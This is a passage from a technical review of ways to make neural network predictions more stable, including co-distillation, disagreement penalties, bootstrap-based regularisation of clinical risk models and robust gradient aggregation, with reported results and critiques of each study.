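This protection disappears if the partner has also memorised the mistake. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar effect in ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100. A student trained from a teacher with nearly 100 per cent training accuracy reached 69.5 per cent test accuracy, while a student trained from another saved version of the same teacher reached 70.7 per cent.

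With λ = 0, the networks train independently. If λ is very large, the labels hardly count, and the networks can keep the penalty low by making the same wrong predictions, such as "cat" for every photograph. Matching the predictions of an untrained network isn't useful, so Anil and colleagues switch the penalty on only after an initial period of ordinary training. *FLMNet* (2026) tested when to start a related penalty, which acts on disagreement between randomly masked versions of one network that predicts clicks on advertisements. The penalty helped most when it started at epoch 4 instead of at the beginning.

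### Where the penalty lowered test error

Johnson and Zhang first tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and 41,000 unlabelled ones. Their baseline, Unsupervised Data Augmentation, already penalises a network for giving different predictions on two altered copies of the same unlabelled image. Adding a second network and a penalty on disagreement with it lowered the test error from 4.33 to 3.95 per cent. Both figures are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.12 points, so the drop is about five times its standard error.

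This experiment used unlabelled images and needed a modified penalty because, without labels, the networks can agree by both making uncertain predictions. Johnson and Zhang therefore compare each network with a model whose weights are a running average of the other network's weights. This averaged model tends to make more confident predictions, and they ignore images on which its confidence is too low.

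The second test used Food101, which contains photographs of 101 dishes. Johnson and Zhang fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network with an objective that favours flat regions of the loss. Adding the disagreement penalty lowered the error from 6.00 to 5.77 per cent, averaged over six networks, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.04. The difference is about 58 of the 25,250 test images. Co-distillation takes about twice as much computation because it trains two networks, but doubling the number of updates did not improve the baseline. Johnson and Zhang report no such check for the CIFAR-10 result, and neither test compares the method with an ensemble of two ordinary networks, which would take about as much computation to train.

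A third set of experiments does include ensembles and also measures inconsistency. The table gives averages over four ResNet-18 models or ensembles trained from scratch on Food101. Each teacher is an ensemble of two ResNet-18 networks.

| Method | Test error | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 17.09% | 0.30 |
| Student of an ordinary ensemble | 15.74% | 0.19 |
| The same, with the penalty for the student | 14.99% | 0.14 |
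| The same, with the penalty for student and teacher | 14.41% | 0.10 |
| Ensemble of two ordinary networks | 14.99% | 0.14 |
| Ensemble of two networks trained with the penalty | 14.07% | 0.10 |

The standard deviations of the errors are at most 0.2 points, so the penalty clearly lowered the error of both students and ensembles. The table has no row for a single network trained with the penalty but without a teacher, so it does not show whether co-distillation alone does as well as an ordinary ensemble.

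Johnson and Zhang presume that ensembles have lower test error because they are more consistent. The table cannot establish this, since averaging two networks cancels part of their seed noise and would lower the loss anyway. Their results with better teachers are also harder to explain by consistency alone. Under distillation without the penalty, replacing the ResNet-18 teacher with two successively stronger ones lowered the student's error from 15.74 to 14.95 and then 14.61 per cent, while inconsistency rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21 and then 0.22. The teacher's strength therefore matters as well as the students' consistency.

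In co-distillation, both networks draw their batches from the same training set, so the penalty targets variation between seeds. Johnson and Zhang did not measure in these experiments whether the penalty also made the predictions less sensitive to the choice of training data.

### Comparisons with equal computing power

*A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of using 16 processors to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ordinary training used all 16 for one network, with batches of 512 images. Co-distillation trained two networks, each on eight processors with batches of 256. Both methods took the same number of steps.

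Ordinary training reached 76.1 per cent accuracy on held-out images. Co-distillation with the usual constant weight decay did worse. Its training loss was also higher, so the network was underfitting, and Sodhani and colleagues concluded that the disagreement penalty and weight decay together regularised too strongly. When they lowered the weight decay to zero in stages, co-distillation almost matched ordinary training.

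They found the same on a translation task with 4.56 million sentence pairs, after removing another regulariser. Co-distillation ended with a higher training loss than ordinary training but nearly the same loss on held-out sentences. It narrowed the generalisation gap without lowering the test loss, as too strong a penalty can in the shrinkage example.

The penalty did help when data were scarce. Sodhani and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of ImageNet, adding epochs to keep the number of updates constant. Co-distillation and the baseline both overfitted more as the data shrank, but co-distillation overfitted less than the baseline, and its advantage in held-out accuracy grew. On a small translation dataset of 153,000 sentence pairs, co-distillation lowered the held-out loss from 2.37 to 2.31. The penalty in *FLMNet* also worked mainly by slowing overfitting. It did not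 make networks with different seeds agree; that required a further stage of distillation across seeds.

If agreement itself helps, adding more networks should help too. On ImageNet, four networks did no better than two, but on the small translation dataset, the score rose from 33.1 for one network to 33.2 for two and 33.9 for eight.

Sodhani and colleagues suspected that the benefit depends on whether the networks learn different things. To test this, they split the output of an early, pre-trained layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier into eight parts and gave each network only one part. With that layer frozen, accuracy kept rising from two networks to eight. When the layer could change, there was little gain beyond four networks. When all the networks trained from scratch on the same part, eight did worse than four. In another experiment, ResNet-50 benefited more from a larger partner network than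 from a copy of itself. A partner seems to help by supplying, through the penalty, information the network lacks.

### Penalising disagreement across different data

Anil and colleagues come closer to testing stability across subsets, because they trained the two networks on different random parts of the data. The networks were language models trained on text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with 128 processors per network. Co-distillation on different data reached the baseline's best held-out loss in half as many steps and then went lower. Its loss curve nearly matched that of an ensemble of two separately trained networks. When both networks trained on the same data, co-distillation was only slightly better than the baseline.

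Anil and colleagues attribute this result to each network learning indirectly from text that only its partner has read, which is a simpler explanation than reduced sensitivity to the data. The generalisation gap was also probably negligible, because the runs covered only 2.3 per cent of the text and the networks had no need to repeat any of it. The loss on each new batch was therefore already an estimate of the test loss. If the gap was negligible, the penalty must have lowered test loss by helping the networks learn faster rather than by narrowing the gap.

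The two networks together used 256 processors and the baseline used 128. However, ordinary training needed just as many steps with 256 processors, because its batches were already too large for further enlargement to help. Co-distillation therefore benefited from processors that would not have helped ordinary training. On ImageNet, again with very large batches, it reached 75 per cent accuracy after 5,250 steps instead of 7,250. Sodhani and colleagues may have found no advantage because they used smaller batches, at which ordinary training still benefits from extra processors.

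Anil and colleagues also measured how much predictions change when a network is retrained, using a dataset of about 43 million advertisements. The table gives averages over five repeats, ± half the range.

| Method | Held-out loss | Average change in prediction between retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.4480 ± 0.001 | 0.029 ± 0.001 |
| Ensemble of two | 0.4461 ± 0.0002 | 0.022 ± 0.002 |
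| One co-distilled network | 0.4458 ± 0.002 | 0.019 ± 0.002 |

Co-distillation cut the change in predictions by about 35 per cent, slightly more than the ensemble did. The improvement in loss is less certain because the ranges overlap. The retrained models used the same data, so these figures again measure variation between seeds.

### Pulling one network towards many resampled ones

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, penalise sensitivity to the data explicitly. Doctors may base treatment on a predicted risk, so it matters if another sample of patients would have given the same person a very different number. The method has three steps:

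1. Draw 200 bootstrap samples from the training set, and train a small network on each.
2. Freeze these 200 networks.
3. Train one final network on the full training set. Its loss includes λ times the average absolute difference between the logarithm of its predicted risk and those of 100 networks picked at random from the 200.

Matijevic and Yau tested this on simulated data and three medical datasets. They measured instability as the average distance between a network's predictions and the median prediction of the bootstrap networks.

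| Dataset | People | Distance without the penalty | Distance with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 4,000 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| GUSTO-I: death within 30 days of a heart attack | 40,830 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| Framingham: coronary heart disease | 4,434 | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| SUPPORT: outcomes of seriously ill patients | 9,103 | 0.092 | 0.071 |

The distance fell on all four datasets, but accuracy, measured by AUC, did not materially change. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so the penalty could have made the predicted risks better or worse without changing the AUC.

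Averaging the 200 bootstrap networks had almost the same drawback and brought the predictions even closer to the median. Matijevic and Yau nevertheless prefer the single network because it is easier to interpret. The averaged networks relied on different measurements. In the Framingham data, for example, blood pressure was the most important predictor for some and among the least important for others.

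A serious weakness of the instability measure is that the penalty directly targets it. If the procedure is averaging ten numbers, for example, the bootstrap averages centre on the original average, so returning that average gives a distance of zero from the centre. Yet the results on two fresh samples still have an expected squared difference of 0.2. A small distance from the bootstrap median therefore doesn't guarantee that another sample of patients would give similar predictions. Testing that would require repeating the whole procedure, including the 200 bootstrap networks, on a separate sample.

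Some of the reported instability may not come from resampling. In GUSTO-I, 87 per cent of the ordinary network's predictions were further from the median than 95 per cent of the bootstrap predictions for the same patient. The figures for Framingham and SUPPORT were 55 and 58 per cent. We would expect about 5 per cent if the ordinary network behaved like another bootstrap network. The ordinary networks therefore seem to have differed systematically from the bootstrap networks, and the penalty may have removed that difference as well as random variation.

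### Agreement without a penalty

Good predictors can agree without any pressure to do so. Let g₁ and g₂ be two models trained on independent samples, let ḡ be their average, and let R be the expected squared loss on new data. Then

E(g₁ − g₂)² = 2(R(g₁) − R(ḡ)) + 2(R(g₂) − R(ḡ)).

If averaging the two models would hardly improve on either one, the right-hand side is small, so the models must nearly agree. When each model is an average of ten numbers, R is 1.10 for each model and 1.05 for the average of the two, so the squared difference is 0.2, as before.

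*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) bounds the disagreement between two models trained on independent samples without coordination, by comparing them with their average. The bounds cover four methods, and in each case the disagreement goes to zero as a setting of the method grows, such as the number of models combined by stacking, the number of rounds of gradient boosting, or the size of the neural network architecture that training optimises over. These results concern sensitivity to the data more directly than co-distillation does.

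The same identity shows that averaging two models' predictions gives a squared loss lower than the models' mean loss by a quarter of their expected squared difference. A penalty that makes the models more similar reduces this benefit, so it helps the ensemble only if it lowers the models' mean loss by more. It evidently did so in Johnson and Zhang's Food101 experiment, where the ensemble's error fell from 14.99 to 14.07 per cent.

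*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) rewarded disagreement, rather than penalising it, between small language models with 3 to 51 million parameters. The models in each ensemble had shared the first part of their training, so they were more alike than independently trained models. The reward more than doubled the spread of their predictions. But the individual models got worse, which cancelled 93 to 106 per cent of the benefit, so more disagreement is not useful in itself either.

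*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compared ensembles that suppress disagreement between their members with ensembles that preserve it, on tasks where human annotators disagree about the labels. Which kind of ensemble did better depended on how the annotators disagreed.

### Suppressing gradients that few examples support

Another way to limit the influence of single examples is to change the update rule. If one example's gradient for a weight is much larger than the others', it shifts an ordinary average but has little effect on a median or a clipped average.

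*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) tested clipping on MNIST with different shares of wrong training labels. For each weight, the method takes the gradients of the 100 examples in a batch and clips the c highest and c lowest to the nearest remaining value. With c of 2 or more, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, so the network was no longer memorising most of the wrong ones. Overfitting also grew more slowly. But clipping made the training data harder to fit, and under heavy clipping both training and test accuracy peaked and then fell.

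Clipping requires a separate gradient for every example, which takes too much computation for ImageNet. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore computed the average gradient for each of three groups of 256 images and updated each weight using the median of the three averages. They trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with this method and compared it with ordinary averaging of the same groups.

| Training images | Gap with averaging | Gap with the median |
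|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 points | 43.34 points |
| Half replaced by noise | 77.13 points | 25.90 points |

In the second row, the gap fell by 51 points, mostly because training accuracy fell. With averaging, the network fitted all of its training data, so subtracting the gap puts its test accuracy at about 23 per cent. With the median, it learned the real images but not the noise, and its training accuracy stayed below 50 per cent, so its test accuracy was no more than about 24 per cent. Test accuracy therefore rose by about one point at most. On real images, it rose by at most 3.8 points.

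Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, skip an update if the gradients of two small batches point in directions that differ too much. With wrong labels in the data, the best threshold required a cosine similarity of at least 0.03, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. This weak requirement made a large difference when many labels were wrong. The table gives accuracy on held-out CIFAR-100 images for ResNet-18.

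| Share of training labels replaced | Ordinary averaging | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 63% |
| 15% | 53% | 60% |
| 30% | 40% | 54% |
| 50% | 33% | 48% |
| 60% | 20% | 39% |
| 75% | 11% | 13% |

The gain with correct labels was only 0.2 points before rounding. On a version of CIFAR-100 where human annotators had mislabelled about 40 per cent of the images, filtering raised test accuracy from 52.1 to 61.4 per cent. Training accuracy fell from 100 to 59.6 per cent, close to the share of correct labels.

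Test accuracy clearly rose here, unlike in the ImageNet experiment with noise images. One likely reason is that the network learns something false about a real photograph from a wrong label, whereas memorising an image of pure noise may harm its accuracy on photographs less.

Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but Chaubard and colleagues searched for the best filtering threshold in each experiment, which gives filtering some advantage. A stricter baseline would be ordinary training stopped at its best point, since Chatterjee found early stopping also works well when labels are wrong. None of the three papers on gradients compared its method with an ensemble or retrained on other subsets to see whether predictions had become more stable. In theory, predictions should have become more stable, but the experiments measured only accuracy and memorisation.

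### When the data change

Stability across random subsets does not protect against errors on data from a different distribution, because a misleading cue found throughout the training data also appears in every random subset.

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cats and trucks, and in 98 per cent of the photographs the cats are indoors and the trucks outdoors. A network that classifies photographs by background alone has a test error of 2 per cent. If we split 50,000 such photographs into random halves, 98 per cent of each half will follow the pattern, give or take about 0.1 percentage points. Networks trained on the two halves would both learn the background rule and agree on every photograph. Inconsistency and output instability would both be zero, so a disagreement penalty would have no effect. If the background later matches the class only half the time, the networks will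 still agree with each other, but both will be wrong on half of the photographs.

A penalty could even raise test error after the change. Suppose a third network classifies by the animal or vehicle itself and is right 95 per cent of the time, whatever the background. If its errors are independent of the background, it disagrees with the first two networks on 6.8 per cent of ordinary photographs. A penalty would push the networks towards a common rule, and the background rule fits the training data better. Adopting that rule would lower the third network's error on ordinary photographs from 5 to 2 per cent but raise its error after the change from 5 to 50 per cent. It would also remove the disagreement that could have warned users of the problem.

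Real networks can perform equally well on ordinary test data despite having learned different rules. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. They then tested the copies on pairs in which the subject and object trade places, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described the same problem in several other areas, including medical imaging and risk prediction from health records.

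Some of the BERT copies may also have disagreed on ordinary sentences, and a penalty could then have reduced that disagreement. But nearly every copy was about equally accurate on those sentences, so they gave little reason to prefer the copies that handled the swapped pairs better.

One could apply the penalty to unlabelled examples from the new setting, much as Johnson and Zhang did with unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. This would target the relevant inputs but would not favour correct answers, because a hundred copies that all misjudged every swapped pair in the same way would incur no penalty.

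Splitting the data by source instead of at random might make the penalty more effective. If the cat photos in one archive were taken indoors and those in another outdoors, networks trained on different archives could disagree about outdoor cats, and penalising that disagreement would discourage reliance on the background. Random subsets contain nearly the same mix of the two archives, so networks trained on them would rarely disagree in this way.
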